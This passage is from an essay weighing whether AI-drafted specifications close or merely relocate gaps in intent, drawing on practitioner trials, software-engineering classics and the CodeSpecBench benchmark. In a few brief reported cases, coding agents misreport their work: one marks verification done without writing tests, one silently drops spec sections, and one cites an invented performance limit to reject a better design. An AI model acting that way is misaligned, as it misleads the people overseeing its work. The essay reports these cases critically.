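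The premise about edge cases depends on the missing items being typical of the kind of system. *Adding New Capability in Existing Scientific Application with LLM Assistance* (2025), a report on writing scientific software with language models, offers some support for this. When the team asked for code straight away, the models wrote the testing system correctly without much difficulty, because it consisted of fairly standard functions. The same approach had "very limited success" on the core problem, and the team recommends working on the specs before generating code. This is one team's experience without a comparison group, but it fits the export example, where general knowledge is enough to decide how to store postcodes but not who counts as a customer.

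Correcting a draft is easier than writing one only if someone notices what is wrong with it. In a demonstration, Brooker asked Kiro for a browser version of the puzzle Towers of Hanoi and could edit its user stories before it moved on to the design. When he played the finished game and clicked "Auto Solve", it started a new game instead of solving the one he was playing. He needed to add only two lines to the requirements file to specify what he wanted, but he discovered that they were missing only by using the program. The third and fifth premises are therefore much stronger when applied to changing a line than to discovering which line to change.

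In *An Introduction to Spec-Driven Development*, Brandt calls the premise about early correction a plausible "bet" that is "not yet proven at scale". Brandt works for the insurer GEICO and favours the practice. He cites a June 2025 report by Faros AI, covering more than 10,000 developers, in which the time spent reviewing code changes rose by 91% as teams adopted AI. A spec adds another document to review, so he advises teams to measure whether it reduces their total review effort or only moves it.

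The speed at which agents write code also weakens this premise. If an agent can rebuild the export in ten minutes, the head of sales loses little by finding a mistake in the finished button instead of the spec. The scientific-software team found it easier to abandon code and start again, because writing it took so little of their time. Early correction still matters when an error does harm before anyone sees it. For example, if the company sends a mailing to customers who asked it to delete their data, rewriting the export will not undo that.

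### Cheaper gaps instead of complete specs

People who hold this view can concede most of these points, because they do not need specs to be complete. Piskala advises teams to use "the minimum level of specification rigor that removes ambiguity" for their situation, and he warns against specs so detailed that they read like code. Brooker is happy for the agent to decide the things he doesn't care about. They can then claim that the gaps AI drafting leaves do less harm than the gaps people used to live with.

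Whether this view is correct depends on the combined effect of AI drafting on the effort of writing the spec, the effort of checking it, and the harm done by whatever it still omits or gets wrong. AI drafting nearly eliminates the writing but may add to the checking, because there is more to read. The view is correct if the writing saved and the harm prevented outweigh the extra checking. If the head of sales spends twenty minutes reading a draft, preventing one column of broken postcodes would probably justify her time. But one mailing to the wrong people could cancel the savings from many such drafts, so a count of the remaining gaps is of little use without an estimate of the harm each could do. Testing the view requires measuring both what drafts contain and how the finished work turns out.

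How much a draft helps also depends on what it replaces. A draft that covers seven of ten decisions is very likely better than a one-sentence request to an agent. Its advantage over older practice is less clear, because a programmer given a short spec would have asked about some of the gaps. If an agent builds from the draft without asking, the remaining gaps may cause more problems even if there are fewer of them.

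## The view that the gap moves into the document

The agent's draft spec for the export button leaves deleted customers out of the file, although the head of sales never decided this. Without a spec, the agent would have made that choice in the code. It made it in the spec instead, as something "the system shall" do, in the same form as the things she asked for.

Critics of AI drafting think that much of the text a draft adds is of this kind. Their relocation argument is that drafting moves, without narrowing, the gap between what the person has decided and what the work requires. Anyone can see that the request doesn't mention deleted customers, but the drafted document appears to deal with them.

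The makers of the tools accept part of this view. GitHub says, "The AI generates the artifacts; you ensure they're right." Critics doubt that people can do this checking, because the drafts are long and fluent and the AI's guesses look just like the instructions. A colleague might ask about deleted customers if the specification didn't mention them, but has no reason to ask when the draft already includes a plausible sentence about them.

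### How a guess becomes a rule

Rafael Fernandes, in *Spec-Driven Development: is it the solution to Vibe Coding?*, retells a trial in which a guess gained authority because it was in the spec. Alex Punnen, an engineer, used Spec Kit to plan a system for querying 180 GB of US elevation data. The agent wrote a five-minute performance limit into the spec as a success criterion without measuring anything. It later used that limit to reject a better design and conceded only when Punnen pressed it. If the agent had gone straight to code, it might still have chosen the poorer design, but it could not have cited a written criterion to support it.

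The constitution for Punnen's project also required a written justification for every new dependency, meaning any outside library the program would rely on. Punnen considered the principles reasonable. But an option built into the programming language never needed a justification, so the agent chose it in every close comparison. This rule accounted for three of the four alternatives the agent rejected. A careful reader would probably have approved the rule, because the problem came from how the agent applied it several steps later.

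Fernandes's account is second-hand and covers one project, so it can't show how often this happens. Some teams also give the document authority on purpose. Brandt wants specs to be the "authoritative source of truth", with code generated from them. Under that policy, an agent that found deleted customers in the export would remove them to match the spec, even if the head of sales needed them there.

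### Böckeler's trial of Kiro and Spec Kit

In her trial, published in October 2025, Böckeler asked Kiro to fix a small bug. Kiro produced a requirements document with 4 user stories and 16 acceptance criteria. In one story, a function had to "handle edge cases gracefully" so that the system would stay robust when new category formats appeared. That wording names no edge case, so although it is phrased as a requirement, it leaves the agent as free as it was before.

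She gave Spec Kit a larger job, a pop-up window that would summarise data from an existing dashboard. The tool produced eight files for this one feature. They repeated each other and the existing code, and some already contained code. "I'd rather review code than all these markdown files," she wrote. She never finished the feature. She thought she could have built it with ordinary AI-assisted coding in the time she spent running Spec Kit and reviewing its output, and would have felt much more in control.

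The agent did not reliably follow the documents either. During planning, Spec Kit had correctly described some classes (units of code) that the project already contained. The agent later mistook these descriptions for new requirements and wrote the classes again. Closer reading would not have caught this, because the descriptions were accurate. The error is evidence against relying on an approved document, but it did not come from a hidden decision.

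Böckeler's complaint is about the volume of generated text, not about specs as such. She often writes some form of spec herself before giving work to an agent, and she considers the principle valuable in many situations.

François Zaninotto, founder of the software company Marmelab, describes a similar volume of text in *The Waterfall Strikes Back* (2025). In his example, a developer used Spec Kit to display the current date in a time-tracking app and got 8 files with 1,300 lines. He complains of hunting for basic mistakes in "overly verbose, expert-sounding prose". He also points out that catching errors in the requirements takes a business analyst, while catching errors in the design takes a developer. The head of sales could judge the line about deleted customers but probably not the database query. Zaninotto grants that the tools occasionally spot a corner case that developers would miss,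 but he thinks this doesn't justify the reading.

### Eberhardt's trial at Scott Logic

In November 2025, Eberhardt, at the consultancy Scott Logic, recorded the time he spent rebuilding a feature with Spec Kit. He had removed the feature, about 1,000 lines of code, from an app he built to log his son's go-kart races. He used GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.5 and split the work into two parts. The first let users add, edit and delete racing circuits, each with a name, coordinates and notes. The second used the phone's location to select the nearest circuit and fill in coordinates.

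| | Circuits, with Spec Kit | Location, with Spec Kit | Both, with Spec Kit | His usual method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's running time | 33.5 minutes | 23.5 minutes | 57 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Lines of Markdown | 2,577 | 2,262 | 4,839 | None |
| Lines of code | 689 | About 300 | About 990 | About 1,000 |
| His own time | 3.5 hours of review | About 2 hours of review | About 5.5 hours | 15 minutes of code review, 9 minutes of testing and small fixes |

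Eberhardt usually asks for an increment that he expects to review in about ten minutes, and tries it as soon as the agent finishes. He then reads the code while the agent builds the next increment. He estimated that he worked around ten times faster this way.

The extra reading did not produce a better program. When he first ran the Spec Kit version, it failed because a form never loaded the list of circuits. He pasted the error message into the chat and the agent fixed it. He could find no fault in the spec that explained the bug, so correcting the spec would not have helped.

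He spent two of the 5.5 hours on the plan for the first feature, which he was not sure he needed to read. One file in the plan was four times as long as the finished module (a self-contained part of the program) it described. Without those two hours, the comparison is still 3.5 hours of review against 24 minutes.

The comparison also favours Eberhardt's usual method because he had already built the feature. He knew what he wanted and could write a clear request, which left little for him to learn from the draft. Even so, the draft included the need to convert his old race records to the new format, which he found insightful. Someone who had never thought about the feature would probably have gained more. Eberhardt also says that he may have used the tool wrongly, or that it may suit people who do not write code.

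Each of these trials is one person's experience with 2025 tools. Driftboatdave reports in *What's New in SpecKit?* that Spec Kit has since moved to a modular system of extensions and presets, which may suit small jobs better. EPAM, which sells software development services, gives a more favourable account in *Using spec kit for brownfield codebase*. It added a feature to an existing application and found that Spec Kit needs supervision and effort at the start, but that the effort is worthwhile for people who know where to focus. The trials are good evidence that these tools could make people read far more than a task justified. They are weaker evidence for the view that the gap moves into the document, because neither Böckeler nor Eberhardt counted the wrong decisions in the documents.

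### A numerical model of the remaining errors

A gap that moves may also shrink. The small model below shows when it does. Its numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose a task needs 100 decisions and the request settles 20 of them. An AI draft fills in the other 80 and gets 15% of those wrong, which makes 12 errors. The person reads half of the draft. If the errors are evenly spread, that half contains 6 of them, and she notices and corrects 60% of the 6, or 3.6 on average. The number left in the approved spec is

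80 × 0.15 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.6) = 8.4.

Without a draft, the agent would have made the same 80 decisions while coding. If it had been wrong just as often, all 12 errors would have gone into the code. So even this shallow reading removes 30% of the errors, although the other 70% now have her approval.

People also find errors later, by reading the code or using the program. Suppose they would normally find half of these errors. Someone who has approved a spec may check the result less carefully, or check only that it matches the spec. The table shows what happens if the share people find falls.

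| Case | Errors in the code | Share found afterwards | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No draft | 12 | 50% | 6.0 |
| Draft, with equally careful checks | 8.4 | 50% | 4.2 |
| Draft, with slightly weaker checks | 8.4 | 40% | 5.0 |
| Draft, with much weaker checks | 8.4 | 20% | 6.7 |

On these numbers, using the draft leaves more errors than having no draft if people find less than about 29% of errors afterwards. But if they would have found less than 30% of the errors without a draft, the draft reduces errors even when they stop checking. A draft is therefore safest for someone who would otherwise accept the agent's work without checking it, and riskiest for a developer who normally tests everything but checks less after approving the spec.

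There are reasons to expect people to check somewhat less carefully. In Zaninotto's example, the agent marked the task "verify implementation" as done without writing any automated tests, and anyone who trusted the task list would have stopped checking. Tests can also mislead. Agarwal and colleagues warn that when one agent writes the spec, the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can pass into all three. A test written from the export's third criterion would pass by confirming that deleted customers are missing from the file.

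The model also assumes that the draft covers all 80 open decisions. Suppose ten of them appear in neither the request nor the draft, such as whether the head of sales wants full records or regional totals. The agent then settles these ten while coding, perhaps without recognising them as choices. If half are wrong, the program has 5 errors that nobody could have corrected in the draft. The agent would have made the same 5 errors without a draft, so the omissions limit the draft's benefit but don't by themselves make it harmful. They do harm if the draft leads people to believe that nothing is missing. Punnen described this danger when he wrote that the result "looks done because every template slot is filled".

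The model counts every error equally, regardless of how much harm the error does. It also leaves out time, which Eberhardt's hours show can matter a lot. O'Reilly's *The right amount of spec for agentic development* places the lowest total cost for most agent work somewhere between no spec and a complete formal one.

### The case for reading a few lines closely

Defenders of AI drafting reply that nobody should read the whole document with equal care, an argument Agarwal and colleagues report from one of the tool makers they interviewed. On this view, the problem statement, key decisions and acceptance criteria express what the person wants, and the rest is background for the agent. Someone who reads only part of a spec is therefore partly using the method as intended.

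This changes the model's result considerably. If the half the person reads contains 10 of the 12 errors, she catches 6 and leaves 6. If she also reads more attentively because there is less to read, and notices 80% of the errors there, she catches 8 and leaves 4.

Defenders add that a spec is shorter than the code, which is often true of the spec itself. Agarwal and colleagues found a median length of 673 words, or about three minutes' reading, in a sample that excluded OpenSpec's archived changes. Eberhardt's first spec had 189 lines for a feature that took 689 lines of code. Most of the Markdown he complained about was in the plan, so his figures fit the defenders' reply better than his conclusion suggests.

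But having fewer lines to read did not save him time. He spent 15 minutes reviewing and adjusting that spec and the short self-assessment that came with it, as long as he usually spends reading the code for both features. Specs also accumulate, with a median of 19 per repository in the same sample. Some people interviewed by Agarwal and colleagues said that in existing systems a spec can become larger than the code.

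The defence is stronger for changes so large that nobody could review the code properly. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026) describes a change to 189 files in a program of 717,000 lines, with no human code review. Before generating any code, the process repeatedly checked the written spec against the existing program until the checks found nothing new. The spec was then frozen, and a further audit compared the generated code with it. The paper calls this relocating control, so moving the scrutiny into the document is the purpose here. This suits a restructuring, where most of the relevant facts are in the existing code, but these checks would not reveal why the head of sales wants her file.

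*Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026) gives two smaller cases from online banking. The author reviewed the specs, which included formal notation, and relied on a mathematical proof and simulation output without reading the code line by line. The AI added some correct rules that the author had not stated. But once the specs grew past a few pages, it sometimes dropped tasks or sections without reporting it. Both results favour short documents, though specs with proofs are much more exact than the usual Markdown.

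*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* goes further and recommends that spec review replace code review as the main check on quality. It argues that an error in the spec reaches every program generated from it, so reviewers should look for errors there. But regenerating the code will not remove a spec error that reviewers miss.

Dexter Horthy, the founder of HumanLayer, which sells a planning tool for coding agents, has moved away from this position. In Heavybit's *The Limits of Lights-Out Coding with Dexter Horthy*, he recalls once believing that people should read the plans and not the code. Horthy (2026), in *Why Software Factories Fail*, says that his company stopped reading code in July 2025. When the agent later could not fix a problem, someone had to investigate code that people had stopped reading months earlier. He now recommends agreeing on the main decisions early and then reading the code.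 He estimates that 30 minutes of planning can save hours of review, but he has not measured this.

*QRSPI*, Cussid-huaz's notes on Horthy's method, argues that reading a 1,000-line plan saves no time, because the reader still has to check the code, whereas a design discussion of about 200 lines lets people change direction with little effort. This supports reading a short document closely but rejects the claim that doing so can replace code review. Horthy has a commercial interest in planning, so his retreat from that claim is more persuasive.

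The defenders' argument also depends on readers knowing which lines matter. A selective reader could easily skip the export's 10,000-customer threshold and Punnen's five-minute limit, because both look like technical details. A draft could help by separating what the person asked for from what the agent assumed. Eberhardt's spec listed eight assumptions, and he found some of them insightful. Such a list helps readers find the agent's guesses quickly, but only those the agent recognised as guesses.

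### What would decide between the two sides

Critics and defenders could both accept the model and disagree about the numbers in it. They would first need to know how many decisions drafts get wrong or leave out, and where the serious errors are. If most are in the problem statement and the acceptance criteria, a few minutes of close reading could remove much of the harm. If they are scattered through thresholds and design choices, someone who reads only those sections will miss them.

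They would also need to know what readers notice and whether approving a spec makes them less careful afterwards. Researchers could test the second point by giving two groups of developers the same faulty program, having only one group approve its spec first, and counting the faults each group finds.

Agarwal and colleagues propose testing how much human review helps by comparing acceptance criteria written by people, criteria written by an agent and reviewed by people, and criteria written by an agent and not reviewed. They would count the defects missed by tests based on each set. If the reviewed criteria miss nearly as many defects as the unreviewed ones, review adds very little. If they do about as well as the criteria people wrote, the relocation argument is much weaker, because people are finding the gap in the document and closing it.

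## The view that intent is settled only during building

The third view is that the head of sales couldn't correct some decisions in the draft however closely she read it, though both sides in the argument about reading assume she could. She may have no preference between full records and regional totals until she opens the file and sees forty thousand rows, so until then the draft contains no mistake for her to find. People who hold this view object to approving what the software must do before anyone has built enough of it to know.

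This is the in-principle version of the incompleteness thesis, and software engineers argued for it decades before an AI system could draft a spec.

### A rational process that people can only imitate

In *A Rational Design Process* (1986), Parnas and Clements examined the ideal of deriving a program from its requirements the way mathematicians derive theorems from axioms. They wrote that nobody had ever built a system that way and that probably nobody ever would.

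They gave seven reasons. The people who commission software mostly don't know exactly what they want, and can't pass on everything they do know. Many details become known only during implementation, and some of them force the designers to backtrack. Even if people had every fact, they could not take in all the details at once. Projects also change for outside reasons. The remaining three reasons are human error, attachment to ideas from earlier projects, and pressure to reuse software written for something else.

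AI drafting helps with some of these. A model can work through hundreds of details without tiring, and may avoid some slips that people make. But its drafts reflect preconceived ideas too, such as the round 10,000-customer threshold in the export's criteria. AI drafting helps much less when customers haven't formed a preference or when facts emerge only during implementation.

Parnas and Clements still recommended writing the documents. They said a team should follow the ideal order as closely as it can, then produce the documents it would have written if it had followed that order perfectly. They called this "faking" a rational process. When a later change makes a document wrong, the team rewrites it as though the change had been part of the original design.

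OpenSpec automates part of this rewriting by merging archived changes into the capability specs, where they look as if they had always been there. But Agarwal and colleagues point out that Parnas and Clements also wanted a record of which alternatives the designers rejected and why. Most archived change records describe what changed but not why. If the team switches the export to regional totals after seeing the first version, the archive will probably contain the totals but not the forty thousand rows that prompted the switch.

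Parnas and Clements still considered early documents useful, even though developers learn during building. They argued that looking for facts before coding leads to a better design and less backtracking, and that a requirements document keeps programmers from deciding requirements by accident. Where information isn't available in time, they wanted writers to mark the gap in the document, as Spec Kit's agent does with "NEEDS CLARIFICATION". They also expected developers to write the first draft, because users are rarely equipped to, and expected user representatives to review and approve it. Kiro's workflow is roughly the same, with an agent in place of the developers.

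### How building changes the requirements

In *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation*, Swartout and Balzer described two ways implementation alters a specification. First, the available technology can force a change. For example, a stack (a list that a program adds to and removes from at one end) may need a maximum size if the programmer stores it in a fixed block of memory. Second, an implementation choice can suggest an addition. If the programmer of a text editor builds its search command on an existing pattern-matching routine that already handles wild cards (symbols that stand for any text), the team may decide to add wild cards to the specification.

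Both could happen with the export. An Excel file has a row limit that a plain text file does not. If the customer page already has a filter by region, the agent might reuse it and export only the customers shown. The head of sales never asked for that, but it could suit her better than the full list. This second discovery doesn't strictly require building, though, because an agent that scans the existing code before drafting could find the filter and ask her about it.

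Nuseibeh (2001), in *Weaving together requirements and architecture*, responded to the same problem with the Twin Peaks model, in which a team develops requirements and architecture together, moving back and forth as both become more detailed. A proposed architecture can make some requirements impossible to meet, and the choice of requirements affects which architecture will work. Finishing either one first produces "artificially frozen requirements documents" or a design that resists desirable changes. The team still keeps its description of the problem separate from its description of the solution. Nuseibeh also wanted users to see possible solutions early, because some requirements, which Barry Boehm had called "I'll Know It When I See It", emerge only after people have looked at a model or prototype.

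He made exceptions for well-defined problem domains and strict contractual procedures, so his argument allows for writing some specs in full beforehand. It may also help explain why so many specs contain implementation detail. One of three explanations Agarwal and colleagues suggest is that people writing a spec before the design may be unable to separate what to build from how to build it.

Kent Beck, who created the agile method Extreme Programming, has raised this objection to spec-driven development. *Fragments* (2026), a post on Martin Fowler's website, quotes him as saying that the descriptions he has seen emphasise writing the whole spec before implementation. He finds it bizarre to assume that "you aren't going to learn anything during implementation" that would change the spec.

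In *A Blast from the Past*, Tornhill compares the practice with model-driven development, an earlier attempt to generate code from design models. He blames its failure partly on poor tools but more on the habit of working in fixed stages. He argues that people solve problems by expressing an idea in code and testing it, and that each round improves their understanding.

### Naur's theory of what programmers know

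The computer scientist Peter Naur went further than the others by arguing that some of what people learn while building cannot be written down. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he held that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of how the program deals with the world. He called this understanding a theory, borrowing the term's sense from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone with a theory in this sense can do a thing well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

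His main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. One group had written it, and a second group wanted to extend it. The second group had the full documentation, the annotated code and personal advice from the first group. Even so, several of its major proposals ignored facilities that the documentation discussed at length, and would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity. The first group spotted these cases at once and offered simple solutions. Years later, after other programmers had modified the compiler without the first group's help, its original structure was still visible but no longer effective.

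Naur argued that adapting a program depends on seeing how a new demand resembles what the program already does. He thought nobody can reduce such resemblances to criteria, just as nobody can for faces, tunes or the taste of wine. In an essay on Naur, Jimmy Miller calls the claim that a theory "could not conceivably be expressed" the incommunicability thesis. He notes that it has won less praise than the rest of Naur's view.

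The compiler example supports a weaker claim than that. Once the group that wrote it saw a concrete proposal, they could explain what was wrong with it, so they could put at least some of their knowledge into words. But they had not managed to write down beforehand every explanation the second group would need. The sales team is in a similar position with frank remarks, which it can recognise but not define. This is enough for the in-principle version of the thesis, because the criteria have to exist before the work does. The compiler example also gives some support to the relocation argument, since the documentation discussed the facilities and its readers still missed their importance.

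### Is a sufficiently detailed spec just code?

In *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), a post on her blog Haskell for all, the programmer Gabriella Gonzalez argues that a spec precise enough to produce a working program reliably has to turn into code or something very like it. She therefore thinks an author would gain nothing by settling in the spec every choice that building reveals.

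Her example is Symphony, an OpenAI program that manages coding agents. OpenAI published its spec and invited people to have an agent build the program from it in any language. The spec lists database fields one by one and contains outright pseudocode, meaning code in an informal notation. It even gives the delay before retrying a failed task. For attempt number *n*, the delay in milliseconds is

min(10,000 × 2^(*n* − 1), 300,000),

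so the program waits 10 seconds, then 20, then 40, up to a default limit of five minutes.

Gonzalez asked Claude Code to build Symphony in Haskell from its spec. The resulting program had several bugs, and even after fixes it made no progress on a sample task of creating an empty repository. The spec was already one sixth the length of OpenAI's own version of the program. She concludes that making the spec more reliable would mean lengthening it until it approached the size of the code.

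Her test is weaker evidence than it seems, because the agent may have failed to follow things the spec stated clearly. She also mentions YAML, a data format with an extremely detailed spec and a test suite. Most programs that read YAML still don't follow the spec completely, but that too is mainly a failure to follow a spec. Finding out whether Symphony's spec lacked necessary information would require comparing each bug in her published code with the spec.

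The argument itself also has a problem. *The Spec-Code Gap* quotes the software writer Hillel Wayne, who describes a spec as an abstraction of code. A set of possible programs satisfies each spec, and the set shrinks as the spec becomes more precise. Code picks out one program, but a client may be happy with any of thousands.

A spec is sufficient if the client would accept every program that satisfies it. Parnas and Clements used this as their standard of completeness. They also required every statement to hold for all acceptable products, so that the spec doesn't rule any of them out. Weber's criteria for the grading report failed the first condition because the report with checkboxes satisfied them and was still wrong. The export's 10,000-customer threshold fails the second if other thresholds would have been just as acceptable.

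Suppose a program involves 30 independent yes-or-no choices and the client cares about 10. The code has to settle all 30, but a sufficient spec needs to state only those 10. About a million different programs (2^20) would satisfy it, and the client would accept any of them. Symphony's retry rule may be an example, since many users would be content with "wait longer after each failure, up to a few minutes" and wouldn't mind whether the first delay was 8 seconds or 12. So a spec can be much shorter than the code and still be sufficient, as long as it omits only choices the client doesn't care about.

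### Who knows which choices matter

An author who leaves out two of the 10 choices that matter relies on the agent to guess them. If the agent has an even chance of guessing acceptably each time, the program is acceptable with probability 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. If it guesses acceptably 90% of the time, the probability is 81%. But if the author states none of the 10, this better agent succeeds only about 35% of the time. Better guessing therefore makes a short spec safer, but the risk still grows with each choice the spec omits.

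Nobody has a complete list of the choices that matter. The head of sales knows what she cares about only among the choices she has heard of, and the agent can list many choices without knowing which of them matter to her. A speaker on a Thoughtworks podcast gives the example of an AI system that may or may not add a database when the instructions are too vague. Someone who describes only what an app should do might not seem to care about databases until she reopens the app and finds her data gone. Naur thought that only someone who understands the whole situation can decide which parts of it are relevant to a program.

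If the agent listed the choices that have visible consequences, the head of sales could mark the ones she cares about. This would work for deleted customers. It would be less reliable for the layout of addresses, because she might think any layout will do until she tries to print labels. People can be wrong about having no preference, and sometimes they find out only when they use the finished product.

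### What practitioners learned by drafting

Gonzalez also doubts that people in a hurry think carefully while they write specs. But some practitioners interviewed by Agarwal and colleagues found that drafting a spec with an agent made their own intent clearer. The agent asked questions and wrote a draft, and in correcting it they saw how the agent had understood them and what they had not yet decided. One said that writing a spec "clarifies the objective even to yourself", and another reads each draft while asking, "is that what I want?" Both had built their own tools for spec-driven development, so they had reason to value it. Users on Reddit also appreciated good clarifying questions, but a few interviewees found it a burden to put their goals into words.

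The participants revised their specs over several rounds, and again when they learned during implementation what they needed. Some who had only a vague idea built a prototype first. One said that creating more things makes a person better at "knowing what you want to create".

This evidence partly fits both the first and third views. A draft can help people discover a preference, which is more than the third view's supporters usually allow when they criticize early documents. But the practitioners' intent kept developing as they built, as Beck would expect. The evidence comes from practitioners' reports of their own thinking, and the study did not measure how many decisions became clear at each stage.

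### A benefit that may not come from the document

Agarwal and colleagues suggest another explanation for the reported benefits of specs over vibe coding, in which a developer chats with an agent and reacts to its output. The gain may come less from giving the agent a spec than from having to state one's goals before delegating. If so, writing a spec could help even if nobody opened it again.

Berry and Wing (1984) made a similar suggestion about human programmers. They noted that writing a spec first and building a prototype first, two very different methods, had both produced good software. With either method, people think carefully about the problem a second time when they write the final implementation. Berry and Wing proposed that this second round of thinking might matter more than anything else about either method.

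Agarwal and colleagues compare the effect to cognitive forcing, which means making people think for themselves before they accept a computer's suggestion. For example, a medical program might ask a doctor to enter a diagnosis before it displays its own. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found in *To trust or to think* that such measures can reduce overreliance on AI.

In spec-driven development, a person might do this thinking when stating the goals or when reading the draft. Reading probably prompts less of it, because the head of sales sees the agent's answer about deleted customers before she has formed her own. An open question, such as "What will you use the file for?", would require more thought from her than suggested answers would. A person who approves a draft without reading it has stated very little and, on this explanation, would gain almost nothing, however good the document was.

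To test the explanation, Agarwal and colleagues propose giving the same tasks to three groups and repeating the comparison across model versions. One group writes a spec and gives it to the agent, one writes a spec but withholds it from the agent, and one writes no spec.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Supplying and withholding the spec work equally well, and both beat having no spec | People benefit from working out their goals |
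| Supplying the spec works best, and withholding it is no better than having none | The agent benefits from the document |
| Supplying the spec works best, and withholding it still beats having none | Both help |

People who withhold their specs must still write their own requests to the agent, or their clearer goals would have little chance to influence its work. The researchers would also have to decide who drafts the specs, because if an agent does most of the writing, the first group may not have worked out its goals at all. A fourth group, whose agents draft specs and build from them without any person reading them, would help isolate the value of the document.

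The choice of task matters just as much. If researchers fix the correct result in advance, they have already settled the intent and cannot observe people learning what they want. Participants would need to build something for their own use and judge it after using it for a while. Their judgements would be harder to compare than test scores, but they would measure what the third view is about.

### The reply that specifications change in short cycles

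Defenders of spec-driven development reply that Beck is criticising something they don't recommend. Brooker (2026), in *Spec Driven Development isn't Waterfall*, calls this a common misconception. An earlier post, Brooker (2025), describes specifications as loops in which a developer and an agent build context through conversation. *The spec driven development triangle* (2026), a talk about a software library that was published without code, also describes the practice as a feedback loop. It presents a trial tool for keeping specs, tests and code in agreement.

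A blog post from Thoughtworks gives the fullest version of the reply. It attributes the failures of waterfall to feedback cycles so long that the design and the code diverged. According to the post, vibe coding has the opposite fault of being too fast and haphazard, which some analysis beforehand corrects. The post recommends that a spec cover the critical path without listing every case, so it doesn't call for completeness at the start either.

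*Considering Spec Driven Development* (2026) shows that the length of the cycle matters a great deal. It warns that people will repeat a historic mistake if they detail a whole system and then have agents build it. But it points out that test-driven development also begins with a specification, in the form of one small test. The programmer writes code that passes the test and learns from that code before writing the next one.

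Short cycles answer Beck's objection for teams that use them. If the head of sales approves a one-page spec in the morning, sees the button that afternoon and asks for regional totals, little work is wasted. The objection still holds for a team that specifies a whole system before building any of it.

A short cycle also has to include the person whose intent is in question. If the agent builds the export, passes its own tests and starts on the next task, the team learns whether the code meets the criteria but not whether the head of sales wants forty thousand rows. Sometimes the team also learns what was wanted too late for a revision to help. For example, a program that converts the company's customer records to a new format may discard information before anyone discovers a use for it.

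Even where revision works, anyone who makes this reply concedes the main point of the in-principle version. A spec that people expect to change after they see the result is not complete when they approve it. The team can use its criteria to check whether the agent did what it was told, but someone still has to judge whether the result is good and then correct the criteria. The final version may describe the finished export accurately, but the team will have written part of it after the work was done, as Parnas and Clements recommended. All that remains of the first view is the claim that redrafting takes little effort, and the value of that claim depends on whether teams keep their specs current.

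The view that intent is settled only during building also needs qualifying, because the head of sales could settle most of the ten decisions about her export before any code existed. People can also learn by seeing something less than a finished product. Agents have made trial versions easier to produce, as well as documents, so someone with a vague idea can build a rough export, look at the file, throw the code away and then write the spec. This may teach the head of sales more than another draft would about whether she needs full records or regional totals, though asking her one question about deleted customers is quicker than building a trial version or writing another draft.

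## What AI drafts leave out and what they invent

If AI drafting closes the gap, a draft for the export button should settle the decisions that the head of sales left unstated the way she would have. We should expect many of the draft's sentences to be guesses if drafting only moves the gap. A single draft can do both, so it helps to separate the ways a draft can fail.

### Four faults in a draft

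A draft can leave out a decision that matters (an omission) or make one differently from how the client would have (a wrong guess). It can also add a demand that the work doesn't require (an invented requirement) or include a vague criterion, which looks like an acceptance criterion but which almost any program would meet.

| Fault | Example from a draft for the export | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
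| Omission | No sentence about postcodes | The spreadsheet program turns 02134 into 2134. |
| Wrong guess | The system shall leave deleted customers out of the file. | She cannot use the file to find out why people leave. |
| Invented requirement | The system shall email a link when an export contains more than 10,000 customers. | She waits for an email every time. |
| Vague criterion | When a record contains unusual characters, the system shall handle them appropriately. | A program that deletes the characters passes, and so does one that keeps them. |

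A wrong guess differs from an invented requirement in that the agent would still have to make the decision if the sentence were deleted. The agent has to include or exclude deleted customers even without the line about them, whereas the button can produce the file without the line about 10,000 customers. The boundary is blurred in practice, because a company with ten million customers would need some rule for large exports, and the threshold would then be a guess at that rule.

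Different people can spot each fault. A programmer who tries to write a test for "appropriately" will find that they can't. Only someone who knows the file's purpose can object to the line about deleted customers. Anyone could ask where 10,000 came from, though few would think to. Omissions are the hardest to find by reading because the draft contains no sentence to object to.

Stricter notation helps mainly with vagueness. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* describes programming languages in which an author can declare that a number must be greater than zero, or that the columns of one matrix must match the rows of another. Such languages don't allow vague words like "appropriately". But according to the page, formal specs move under-specification elsewhere rather than remove it. A formal spec for the export could require every postcode to have five characters and still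 have no rule about deleted customers.

### How CodeSpecBench tests a specification

If a spec is itself a program, researchers can run it to find its faults. *CodeSpecBench* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested specs from 15 AI models this way. Each spec consisted of Python functions, with a precondition to check whether an input is legitimate and a postcondition to check whether the result is right.

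One task is to find the positions of two different numbers in a list that add up to a given target. For the list 3, 2, 4 and the target 6, the answer is positions 1 and 2, counting from zero. A postcondition that checked only the sum would omit the requirement to use two different numbers, so it would also accept position 0 used twice, because 3 + 3 = 6. A postcondition that required the smaller position to come first would contain an invented requirement, because the task doesn't specify an order.

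A spec passed only if it accepted every valid test and rejected every invalid one. Accepting an invalid test suggests an omission or a vague criterion, while rejecting a valid test suggests a wrong guess or an invented requirement.

The benchmark has two parts. One contains 2,494 short programming exercises, with about 218 tests each. Many of the invalid tests are wrong answers that other models gave when attempting the exercise. The other part contains 500 bug reports and feature requests (issues) from 12 open-source Python projects. For each issue, the model received the report, the relevant code, and the names and inputs of the functions that the developers had changed to resolve it. Its spec then had to accept the behaviour of the repaired program and reject that of the faulty one.

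The table gives the percentage of specs that met each condition for four of the strongest models.

| Model | Exercises: accepted all valid tests | Exercises: rejected all invalid tests | Exercises: passed | Issues: accepted all valid tests | Issues: rejected all invalid tests | Issues: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.0 | 46.0 | 40.5 | 37.4 | 57.2 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 52.8 | 46.2 | 30.8 | 53.0 | 18.2 |
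| GPT-5-mini | 82.0 | 59.7 | 47.0 | 19.6 | 45.8 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5 | 75.1 | 52.4 | 40.2 | 18.8 | 58.6 | 8.6 |

On the exercises, the specs were mostly too loose. They allowed valid behaviour but also some invalid behaviour. Mistakes about the type or range of values made up 48% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 54% of those of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Treating a postcode as a number would be one such mistake.

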